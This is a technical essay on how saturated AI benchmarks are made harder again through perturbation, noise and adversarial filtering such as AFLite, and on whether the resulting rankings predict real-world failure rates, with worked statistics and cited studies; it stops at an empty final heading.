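# Artificially hardened benchmarks and whether they predict real-world failures

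## What a saturated benchmark is and how it is made hard again

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be answering exam questions for a language model, classifying photographs for an image classifier, or putting a bowl on a plate for a simulated robot arm. Researchers run different AI systems on the same tasks and compare the scores, and developers use those comparisons to decide what to build next or whether a system is safe to release. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems get nearly every task right. Their scores then barely differ, and their ranking is largely luck.

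Evaluators often respond to saturation by hardening the test. They alter existing tasks or remove the easy ones until scores fall and spread out again. This produces a new ranking, but doesn't establish whether the lowest-ranked systems will fail most in real use.

### Saturation and stagnation

People have used "saturated" to mean several things, such as that scores match human performance or that progress has slowed. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed on the test. Their definition leaves out human performance, since two systems can both beat people and still differ measurably from each other.

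A test has stagnated if it meets only the condition of indistinguishable scores. For example, the top five systems on LiveBench, a language-model benchmark whose maintainers keep refreshing the questions, score within 1.09 percentage points of each other, but at about 79%, so a fifth of the test is still unsolved. The systems may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or contain bad questions. A new kind of model can also end stagnation without any change to the test, as Akhtar and Reuel (2026) report for the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Hardening a stagnated test has little point because the test is already hard.

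The highest score a model can reach on a benchmark can be hard to determine. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which models write changes to real software projects, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some broken tasks reject correct solutions, which pushes the reachable score below 100%. Others accept incomplete solutions. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least about ten points of that 80.3% came from broken ones.

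### Putting a number on it

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index. They take the scores of the first and fifth systems, s₁ and s₅, and divide the gap between them by its standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone would move the gap. The result is R, and the index is

S = exp(−R²).

If the gap is zero, S is 1. If the gap is many times larger than the noise, S is close to 0. They label 0.7 and above "high" saturation and 0.9 and above "very high". The standard error comes from the usual formula for a proportion, applied to both systems:

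SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

Here m is an "effective" number of test items, and by default they set it to the square root of the real number.

Math-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, shows how this works. The best system in their data scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%.

- The effective size m is √500, or about 22.4.
- The two products are 0.992 × 0.008 = 0.0079 and 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, which add up to 0.0256.
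- SE = √(0.0256 / 22.4) ≈ 0.034.
- R = 0.010 / 0.034 ≈ 0.30.
- S = exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.92, so saturation is very high.

The saturation verdict can depend on the use of the square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the real sizes the largest would get tiny standard errors and look unsaturated almost automatically. But it is a compromise, and ordinary statistics would use all 500 items in Math-500. That lowers the standard error to 0.007, raises R to 1.4 and reduces S to about 0.14, which counts as "low" saturation, so the verdict flips even though the systems and questions are the same. LiveBench still has an S of about 0.70 when all 1,000 of its questions are used, so its verdict barely holds.

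Systems can also be statistically indistinguishable when the index is low. With all 500 items, a gap must exceed 1.96 × 0.007, or about 0.014, to pass the conventional 95% test, and the gap here is 0.010. In general, the first and fifth systems pass that test only when R exceeds 1.96, which means S must be below about 0.02. The square root can also make systems look much less distinguishable than they are. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the first and fifth systems are 11.4 points apart, but R is only 1.23, too small to pass. With all 2,500 questions, R would be nearly 9.

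The formula also treats the two systems as if they had answered different questions, and neither choice of m fixes this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing systems question by question, because they tend to find the same questions hard and much of the noise then cancels. On Math-500 the best system missed 4 questions and the fifth missed 9. If the 4 are all among the 9, the systems disagree on just five questions, all in favour of the leader, and Miller's paired formula gives a gap of 2.2 standard errors, enough to call it real. An exact calculation gives weaker evidence, since five coin flips come up all heads or all tails about 6% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formulas give error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and although Math-500 has 500, only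 five of them carry any information about this gap.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost resolution without making the benchmark harder. A language model can answer the same question differently on each run, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. On MATH500, the noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the prediction noise, so averaging over repeated runs helps a great deal. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4 when evaluators compare models question by question and average over runs. Evaluators whose top models score close together should probably try this before making the benchmark harder.

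Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The index doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum, so LiveBench counts as saturated, with an index of 0.99, even though the top score on it is only 79%. The 29 are best read as tests that no longer separate the leading systems under one particular error model. Some have been solved, while scores on others have stalled below the maximum. Smaller and older tests tended to score higher on the index. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

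### Three ways to harden a test

**Perturbing the inputs** means changing a task in a way that should leave the right answer, or the goal, intact. For example, if a robot arm can put a bowl on a plate, the evaluator shifts the camera slightly left and runs the task again. LIBERO-Plus makes this change and many others to a widely used suite of robot tasks. For written questions, *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) lists shuffling, swapping in synonyms and inserting distractors as the common perturbations, none of which changes the underlying reasoning.

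*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the answer options from several multiple-choice questions about the same passage into one list and asks the model to match each question to its answer. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing the whole group right falls from about one in a thousand to about one in two million. More importantly, a model can no longer rely on eliminating three implausible options. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, the strongest model lost 3 points, the two hardest-hit models lost 24, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 points to 46.

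An evaluator can make a saturated benchmark harder by adding noise to sensor readings or actions. With a simulated walking robot, for example, the evaluator can add a small random number to the knee-angle reading before the controller receives it, or to the command the controller sends to the motor. The evaluator can increase the noise until the controllers' scores differ. ImageNet-C applies the same idea to photographs, using blur and artificial weather as well as noise.

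An evaluator can make a saturated benchmark hard again by filtering it, keeping the hard items and discarding the rest. The strictest form, adversarial filtering, keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. If a model fails 60 questions out of 1,000, those 60 become the new test. The best-known examples are AFLite, a filtering algorithm, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard classifier mislabels. Looser filtering is routine. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, removed saturated questions from one component of its main index and adopted a 40-question hard subset for another when it updated the index in October.

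*MMGist* (2026) reports results for 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 vision-language benchmarks. Average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. Removing these items is attractive because they cost money to run and barely help show which model is better. No model solved another 695 items, but manual checks found that 27.8% of those were defective, so a filter that keeps whatever models fail will also keep defective items.

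A filter can also be too lenient to make a test hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a new test of elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and admitted a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The top five models still scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. Their scores spread out, to between 80.5% and 92.4%, when Kelly and colleagues required them to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of each question. If errors were independent, a model that is right 98% of the time would get four in a row right 92% of the time, and a model at 96% would do so 85% of the time, so repetition would widen a two-point gap to seven points.

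Attempts to harden a test don't always make it harder. *VeRA* (2026) reports models' accuracy on modified problems from four sets of competition mathematics. Accuracy fell by about 16 points on the two saturated sets, where models had scored 89.8% and 84.9% on the original problems. It barely changed on a set where they had scored 58.3%, and it rose from 31.8% to 44.6% on the hardest set.

### Why not write a new test?

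People often replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this "retire-and-replace" in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, and point to MMLU giving way to MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro. It is difficult to find people who can write the harder questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) observes that plenty of people can write easy and medium questions, but a hard one needs someone who works near the limit of human knowledge in the subject, has a feel for what models will still get wrong, and can supply an answer that others can check. The work then has to be repeated for the next benchmark.

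Altering an old test avoids most of that, because the answer key and the grading code already exist. In a simulator, adding noise takes only a few lines of code. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which language models rewrite existing questions to a target difficulty and human experts check only the final selection. This scales better than commissioning new questions and keeps the original's format and style.

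Nadgir and colleagues prefer instead to keep the saturated test and measure something other than accuracy. They use CORE-Bench, in which an AI agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper. On the corrected version, the best agent solved all 39 tasks, but agents with indistinguishable accuracy differed in cost and in consistency from run to run. Agents with near-perfect scores also exposed many shortcuts and grading errors in the original tasks that lower-scoring agents had not.

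### Measuring whether two rankings agree

To compare the ranking from a hardened test with one from the original test or from real use, researchers usually calculate a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Five of the language models that Eltahir and colleagues ran on QuALITY provide an example.

| System | Multiple choice | Rank | Pooled options | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.955 | 1 | 0.923 | 1 |
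| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 2 | 0.787 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.827 | 3 | 0.690 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.766 | 4 | 0.562 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.731 | 5 | 0.583 | 4 |

Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. If each system is plotted as a point, with its old score on one axis and its new score on the other, Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Here r is 0.98. Because r depends on the distances between scores, one system far ahead of the rest can produce a high r even when the other systems' old and new scores show little relation.

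Rank correlation depends only on the order of the systems, not on the distances between their scores. With n systems and no ties, Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is each system's change in rank. Here two of the five systems moved by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's τ is based on pairs of systems. Of the ten pairs, nine keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

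The one reversal may not be real. Eltahir and colleagues found that rebuilding the pooled test with a different random seed moved scores by up to 0.03, and the two models that swapped places are 0.021 apart on that test. With only five systems, a ρ of 0.9 or more would also occur by chance about 4% of the time, because 5 of the 120 possible orderings produce one. Over all eleven text models, ρ on QuALITY was 0.97. On the image and video tests it was lower, between 0.65 and 0.82, and on one of them a model dropped from fourth to last out of nine.

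Two sets of scores can correlate strongly and still differ in level. When Akhtar and colleagues recomputed their index with the full number of items instead of its square root, the order of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept the same saturation label.

A correlation between an original test and its hardened version cannot show which one better predicts anything else. A ρ of 0.97 means that hardening mostly spread out the scores within the existing ranking, while a ρ of 0.65 means that the ranking changed, possibly for the worse.

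### Four questions for a hardened test

1. **Does it separate the systems?** Lower scores are not enough, because random error grows as scores move towards the middle of the scale. On 500 items, two systems near 99% need a gap of a little over one point to pass the 95% test, but two systems near 50% need about six. With 40 items they need about 22, unless the evaluator pairs the questions or averages over repeated runs.

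2. **Does its ranking match the ranking in real use?** This is the core of predictive validity, meaning how well test scores forecast an outcome that somebody measured outside the test. Answering it takes a record of failures in use for the same systems, and a rank correlation between that record and the scores.

3. **Do systems fail for the same reasons?** A robot might fail the hardened test because the camera moved and fail in a warehouse because the boxes are shiny. The two rankings could still agree for a while. But an engineer who fixed the camera problem would raise the robot's score and leave the warehouse failures where they were. What has to match is the failure profile, the pattern of which conditions hurt a system most and which hurt it least.

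4. **Does it forecast how often they fail?** Suppose one system fails 40% of a hardened test and another fails 20%, while in use they fail once in a thousand tasks and once in two thousand. The ranking is right and so is the ratio. Anyone who took the test's failure rates at face value would still be wrong by a factor of 400.

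## Why a wider spread of scores need not predict failures

How often a system fails in use depends on how often it meets each kind of condition and how often it fails there. Suppose a share w₁ of its use takes place in condition 1, where it fails at rate f₁, and so on for the other conditions. Its overall failure rate is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where the weights add up to 1.

Software engineers call this set of weights the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the formula to classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often an input lands in each cell and how often the classifier gets it wrong there, multiply the two rates, and add up the results. A toy problem with two numbers per input took 62,500 cells, and a photograph, which has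 thousands of numbers, would need far more. Existing datasets are a poor guide to the weights because developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every category, however often each one appears in use.

A score on a hardened test is the same sum with different weights. The test's designer sets those weights, often without meaning to, by deciding how many items get each perturbation. An evaluator who runs a robot 200 times with noisy sensors and 200 times with displaced objects has given each condition a weight of one half.

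### A worked example

Take two robot controllers, A and B, that are equally good in clean conditions.

| Condition | A fails | B fails | Weight in the hardened test | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 1% | 0% | 65% |
| Sensor noise | 40% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Displaced objects | 5% | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The original, clean test can't separate them. On the hardened test A fails 22.5% of the time (half of 40% plus half of 5%) and B fails 15%, so B wins by 7.5 points. In use, the order reverses:

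- A: 0.05 × 40% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.65 × 1% ≈ 4.2%
- B: 0.05 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% + 0.65 × 1% ≈ 7.2%

A buyer who trusted the hardened test would choose B and get about 70% more failures than necessary. Every failure rate in the table is exact, so measurement error doesn't explain the wrong choice. Running the test more times would only make the evaluator more confident in B.

The example also shows that the buyer can avoid the mistake without knowing precise weights. A is 30 points worse than B under noise and 15 points better with displaced objects, so A and B break even when displacement is twice as common as noise. The two conditions are equally common in the hardened test, but displacement is six times as common as noise in use. The buyer only needs a good idea of whether displacement is more than twice as common as noise in the warehouse.

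### When the order has to hold

The gap between two systems' failure rates is also a weighted sum of the gaps in each condition. If A is at least as good as B in every condition, no choice of weights can give A the higher failure rate. If each system is better in some condition, a designer could make either one win by putting all the weight on a condition where it is better.

This guarantee covers only tested conditions. It also holds only if a system fails as often under the test's version of a condition as under the real one. A controller that copes with small random errors in a sensor reading may still fail when the sensor freezes.

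Systems that are at least as good as their rivals everywhere may be uncommon. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) gave nine language models true mathematical statements to judge, reworded in eight ways, and no model was at least as good as all the others on all eight. When the rewording swapped the sides of an inequality, GPT-4o never failed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the time. When it replaced a term such as "prime" with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Sonnet 6%. By the same arithmetic as for the robots, Sonnet would do better overall only if spelled-out definitions were more than about four times as common as swapped inequalities. That ratio is very rough because there were only 50 theorems, and the gap on definitions is about two of them.

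### How much the weights can matter

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average score over six benchmarks. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) reweighted those benchmarks at random 10,000 times for 4,576 models. The weights apply to whole benchmarks instead of conditions, but the calculation is the same. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the winner changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first. The winner changed in 12% of trials when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very lopsided. The model that leads under equal weights ranks only 441st on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

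Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.96), so weighting all six equally counts roughly the same ability twice. Dropping MMLU-Pro leaves the overall ranking nearly intact (Kendall's τ of 0.946), and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten, but the leader falls to fourth. A rank correlation over thousands of models mostly reflects pairs of models that are easy to tell apart, while someone choosing a model usually cares about the first few places.

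Sometimes no weighted average of two benchmarks can track both well. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have correlation ρ, no positively weighted average can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both of them. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a ceiling of 0.42, so an average of the two would be a weak guide to either. Across all 4,576 models the correlation is about +0.5, and the ceiling rises to 0.87. The correlation is higher largely because big models beat small ones on both tests, which hides the trade-off among models of similar size. The systems at the top of a saturated benchmark are also a narrow group, so trade-offs that barely show in a large leaderboard could matter a good deal among them.

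Sha and Zhao compare benchmarks only with each other. Their results show that the winner depends on the weights, but finding the right weights would require data from real-world use.

### Reliable rankings and valid ones

A ranking is reliable if repeating the test, perhaps with new items of the same kind, gives the same order, and it is valid if it means what people take it to mean. If an evaluator ran the robot test above a hundred times and B came out ahead every time, the ranking would be very reliable but still invalid as a forecast of failures in that warehouse.

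Paul argues in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that people confuse two claims when they quote a benchmark score. Reliability is enough to claim that one method beats another on the benchmark, but claiming that a system has some capability requires validity, because that claim extends beyond the benchmark's items. Predicting failures in use also extends beyond those items, so it requires validity too.

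A test can also be more valid for one system than for another. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's capability only if someone has validated it for that system, because systems have different optimisation histories. Suppose B's developer had trained it on the same noise that the hardened test uses. B's 10% failure rate under noise would then be weaker evidence about its performance with real sensors than the same rate from a controller that wasn't trained on that noise.

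An original test and a shifted version of it can agree because both reward the same shortcut, so their agreement doesn't establish that either is valid. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes research by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on this problem. In one example, a model was trained to spot collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. If the shifted test also has tubes in its positive images, models that rely on them will do well on both tests and the two rankings will agree. The patients who matter most have a collapsed lung and no tube yet, but they barely affect the score on either test. Salaudeen and Koyejo found this kind of agreement in many image datasets commonly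 used to test generalisation, and they recommend choosing tests that don't show it.

### When a test is too hard

Hardening can also make a benchmark too difficult. If an evaluator adds so much sensor noise that every controller fails almost immediately, the scores bunch together at the bottom and the ranking again depends largely on luck. This is called a floor effect, and it is the opposite of saturation.

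On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing. Suppose one model can solve 2% of the questions on a very hard four-option test, another can solve 4%, and both guess the rest. Their expected scores are 26.5% and 28%. The second model can solve twice as many questions, but on a 500-question test the first would score higher about 30% of the time. Comparing the models question by question helps a lot near the ceiling but hardly helps here, because the models guess independently and the noise from their guesses doesn't cancel.

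*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six four-option benchmarks, where guessing would score about 25%. Six of the models averaged 24%. On each benchmark, those six scored within about a point of one another, for instance 22% or 23% on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. They were probably choosing the same option number nearly every time. A ranking of these six would not measure what they know, although the same tests easily separated the stronger models.

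A score can also be low because the test now measures something different. Paul argues that scores collapse when a new version changes the structure of the task, citing ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, where scores fell from 84.6% on the second version to 0.37% on the third. A score that low also leaves very little room for ranking, since any system that did worse would have to score between 0.37% and zero. By contrast, scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, and the ranking stayed the same.

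Strong filtering can push scores towards the floor too, because it keeps only items that some model failed.

### Do rankings survive rewording?

Rewording is a convenient test of these ideas, because it should leave the right answer unchanged and evaluators can easily apply it to thousands of questions. Paul predicts that such changes will preserve rankings, and reports a τ above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions. Lunardi and colleagues had already published a set of exactly that size, with the same result. They had a language model write five rewordings of each question, then redrew each benchmark 1,000 times, picking one version of every question at random. They compared each model's median accuracy across these draws with its original accuracy. On all six benchmarks τ was above 0.9, even though most models lost accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34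 models did clearly worse on the reworded questions.

This is good evidence of reliability, but in an easy case. The 34 models' averages ranged from 24% to 87%, and a loss of a few points can't reorder models that are 20 points apart. τ is also insensitive to reordering among a few models. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and reversing the order of the top eight changes only 28 of them, which leaves τ at 0.90. So a τ of 0.9 doesn't establish that the leading models stayed in order, and evaluators harden tests because the leading models' scores are close together.

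The results in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) fit this reading. The study replaced words with synonyms, or rearranged sentences, in three benchmarks and ran 23 models on them.

| Benchmark | τ after synonyms | τ after rearranging |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (clinical guidelines) | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The ranking changed least on MMLU, which had over 15,000 questions and scores from 13% to 86%. On SQuAD, 21 of the 23 models scored between 64% and 87% on only 1,000 questions, and rearranging the sentences moved gpt-oss-120b from 14th to 9th. How much a ranking changes probably depends as much on the original gaps between the models as on the perturbation.

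Replacing words with synonyms lowered the models' MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 points, but some of that loss may come from damaged questions. In the example Kostić and colleagues give, "Hierarchy of needs" becomes "Ladder of necessities" and "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of psychological theories, and a psychology student might not recognize the new versions either. Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, and conclude that size doesn't guarantee robustness. A floor effect could explain part of this, since the smallest model started at 13% and had very little accuracy to lose.

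Faulty rewordings can also change a ranking. Thomas and Thomas audited MathCheck, a published benchmark of reworded mathematics problems, by looking for versions that most models failed after passing the original. They flagged 4 bad rewordings among 129 groups of questions. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to last among four models, because its answers to them had matched the faulty answer key.

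### Is there anything left to find near the ceiling?

Paul's second result compares two models that both score 100% on the original test. By a measure he calls the Robustness Ratio, they differ about 40-fold in how sensitive they are to paraphrase. But we can't tell from this ratio alone how often to expect failures. Failure rates of 0.1% and 4% differ 40-fold, and so do rates of 2% and 80%.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models mostly become robust on a task as they become good at it, so measuring robustness separately deserves less effort. They took 100 examples from each of six classification datasets and ran nine open-weight models on every example in 24 configurations, which varied the paraphrase, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output, and noise in the text. A model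 counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the model and dataset pairs, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

They also checked whether high accuracy alone could explain this result. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would be right in all 24 configurations only 48% of the time. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the models had to label as positive or negative, accuracy was 95% to 97%. Random errors would have produced a consistency of 33% to 54%, but the models' consistency was 81% to 94%. Their errors cluster on a minority of difficult reviews, and they label the easy ones correctly however the prompt looks. This supports the idea that competence brings robustness.

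The 92.4% is much less informative for choosing between models on a saturated test. Average accuracy ran from 45% on the hardest dataset to 97% on the easiest, and a trend over that range can be very strong and still leave plenty of variation at the top. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' own data, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were a point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the examples and the smaller on 56%. With 100 examples, that 22-point gap in consistency is more than three standard errors. A model can also be consistent without being correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is perfectly robust but useless because it answers "dogs" to every picture.

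Thomas and Thomas come closest to settling the matter, because they hold accuracy fixed. They took the 43 theorems that all nine models judged correctly in the original wording, and counted how many each model got wrong under at least one equivalent rewording. DeepSeek V3 got 2 wrong (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 wrong (41.9%). Repeated sampling showed that most of these flips were systematic. Across the models, higher accuracy went with fewer flips (Spearman −0.57), the trend that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe. But flip rates still differed ninefold among models with identical scores on the original theorems.

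Thomas and Thomas also report a simpler measure, how often each model got every version of a theorem right, but it exaggerates how much the models differ in robustness. It ranged from 50% to 82%, and most of that spread comes from compounding, as with repeated runs. With about six versions per theorem, independent errors alone would turn a ten-point gap in accuracy into a 40-point gap. An evaluator who hardens a test by requiring success on every version will therefore get a wide spread even if the models are equally robust. Even the better measure clearly separated only one model, Haiku, from the rest. Most of the others fell between 8% and 18%, too close to rank with 50 theorems.

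The findings of Paul and of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues don't really conflict. One concerns two models with the same score, and the other a trend across tasks of very different difficulty. A model that fails on 0.1% of paraphrases and one that fails on 4% would both be near the top of that trend, but over a million questions the first would fail 1,000 times and the second 40,000 times. The disagreement is over what to do next, and the evidence favours continuing to measure. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues studied differed in reliability even when their accuracy was indistinguishable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model agents, cites another study in which recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only classification, whereas an agent that has to get many steps right in a row has more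 chances to go wrong.

The weight given to each kind of prompt change matters here too. Adding paraphrases to a test probably brings it closer to real use, because people ask language models questions in their own words. But two thirds of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' configurations replaced the prompt's spaces with another character, such as a tab, or added a string of random characters at each end. Few users would type anything like that, yet a model that answered every normal version of a review correctly could still count as inconsistent because of its answers to the versions with tabs.

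## Keeping only the items a model gets wrong

Adversarial filtering removes every item that the adversary model gets right, so it reweights a benchmark more drastically than perturbation does. The removed items may still be common in real-world use, and other systems may fail them.

Suppose models A and B each answer 95% of 1,000 items correctly. Each misses 50 items, including 25 that both miss. An evaluator uses A as the adversary and keeps only the 50 items that A missed. A now scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they were equally accurate on the full set. Using B as the adversary would have reversed the scores. The filter also removes the 25 items that only B missed, which are half of B's known failures.

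The error rate of any model X on the filtered test is the share of A's errors that X repeats:

error rate of X = (items that both X and A miss) / (items that A misses)

So the score depends heavily on how much X resembles A. A third model, C, might answer only 90% of the original items correctly, making twice as many mistakes as B, but with errors unrelated to A's. On the filtered test, C would miss about 5 of the 50 items and score about 90%, 40 points above B.

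Filtering also concentrates bad labels. If 10 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and A answered those items correctly, its answers count as errors and all 10 items survive the filter. Bad labels rise from 1% of the test to 20%, and a perfect model would score only 80%. This is plausible, given the defective items in *MMGist*.

The evaluator could be fairer by keeping every item that either A or B missed. That leaves 75 items, of which each model misses 50, so both score 33%. But this only rescales the old result, because both models got the discarded items right. It also favours any later model, because the test no longer includes the items that only that model would fail.

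### How AFLite works

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", is less crude than keeping one model's errors. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it to build a test of common sense in which a model fills the gap in a sentence with one of two options. They had about 53,000 items and used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the adversary. The procedure goes like this:

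1. Train RoBERTa briefly on 6,000 of the items and discard those. Then use it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Draw 10,000 items at random, and train a simple linear classifier to pick the right option from the embeddings alone. Have it guess the answers to all the items outside its training sample. Do this 64 times, with a new random sample each time.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of guesses about it that were right.
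4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, but never remove one that scores below 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with what is left, and stop once fewer than 500 items reach 0.75.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers train without a given item. If 45 of those 50 classify it correctly, its score is 0.9 and it is a candidate for removal. If only 30 do, its score is 0.6 and it stays. RoBERTa may well get a surviving item right after full training, so the surviving items aren't simply its failures. In WinoGrande, about 12,300 of the 47,000 items survived. The best model scored 79.1% on the filtered set, and people scored 94.0%.

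This version filters the data before it is split into training and test sets, so test items help to train the classifiers that decide which items stay. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, devised a variant that filters only the evaluation data. They ran AFLite on the training items as usual, and in each round had the same classifiers predict the answers to the evaluation items. They then removed every evaluation item that scored 0.75 or more, with no limit per round. With most adversaries, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation items.

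### The case for filtering

Defenders of filtering say that easy items are often easy for a bad reason. Datasets contain artefacts, accidental patterns that give away the answer. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. RoBERTa scores 72.0% on SNLI when it sees only the second sentence. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that filtering with AFLite lowered this score to 48.5%.

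The AFLite paper's cleanest evidence comes from artificial data with a planted artefact. The researchers generated points in two concentric rings, which a linear classifier can't tell apart, and gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed the ring. In the version with the most space between the rings, a linear classifier scored 83.5% and a more flexible one, which can learn the rings, scored 97.0%. After AFLite filtered the data, they scored 50.7% and 90.7%. The difference between their scores grew from 13.5 points to 40, as it should have, because the linear classifier had been relying on the planted features.

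Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on filtered SNLI and tested it on HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that judge by word overlap. On two of the three groups of items in HANS, RoBERTa scored 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI, and 46.3% and 38.5% after training on the third of SNLI that AFLite kept. On other outside tests, the difference was usually a point or two, in either direction. This is decent evidence that training on the discarded items made RoBERTa rely more on word overlap. But the experiment was about filtering training data, and they ran only one kind of model on HANS, so we can't tell whether scores on a filtered test would rank different models correctly.

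The accuracies on SNLI itself show how much the results depend on the adversary. Le Bras and colleagues retrained each model on the filtered data before testing it.

| Adversary | ESIM+ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM+GloVe | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

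The three models keep their order in every row, which counts in favour of filtering, but the gaps between them vary with the model that does the filtering. RoBERTa leads BERT by 4.2 points when the older ESIM model filters, by 9.6 when BERT does, and by 5.6 when RoBERTa does. People lead RoBERTa by 3.4 points with ESIM filtering and by 15.2 with RoBERTa filtering. Some of that increase may come from a stronger filtering model finding more artefacts, but picking items with RoBERTa's own embeddings must also put RoBERTa at a disadvantage. The smaller training set matters less, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample the same size as the most heavily filtered set.

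AFLite cannot distinguish artefacts from questions that are simply easy. One SNLI item it discarded pairs a description of a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with the sentence "A man smiles." The second sentence follows from the first, and there is nothing wrong with the question. One item it kept pairs a description of an older gentleman speaking at a podium with "A man giving a speech". The official answer is that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, but many sensible people would disagree. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may remove genuinely easy examples. If such examples are common in real use, a test without them will overstate how often systems fail.

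### Eighteen adversaries, eighteen rankings

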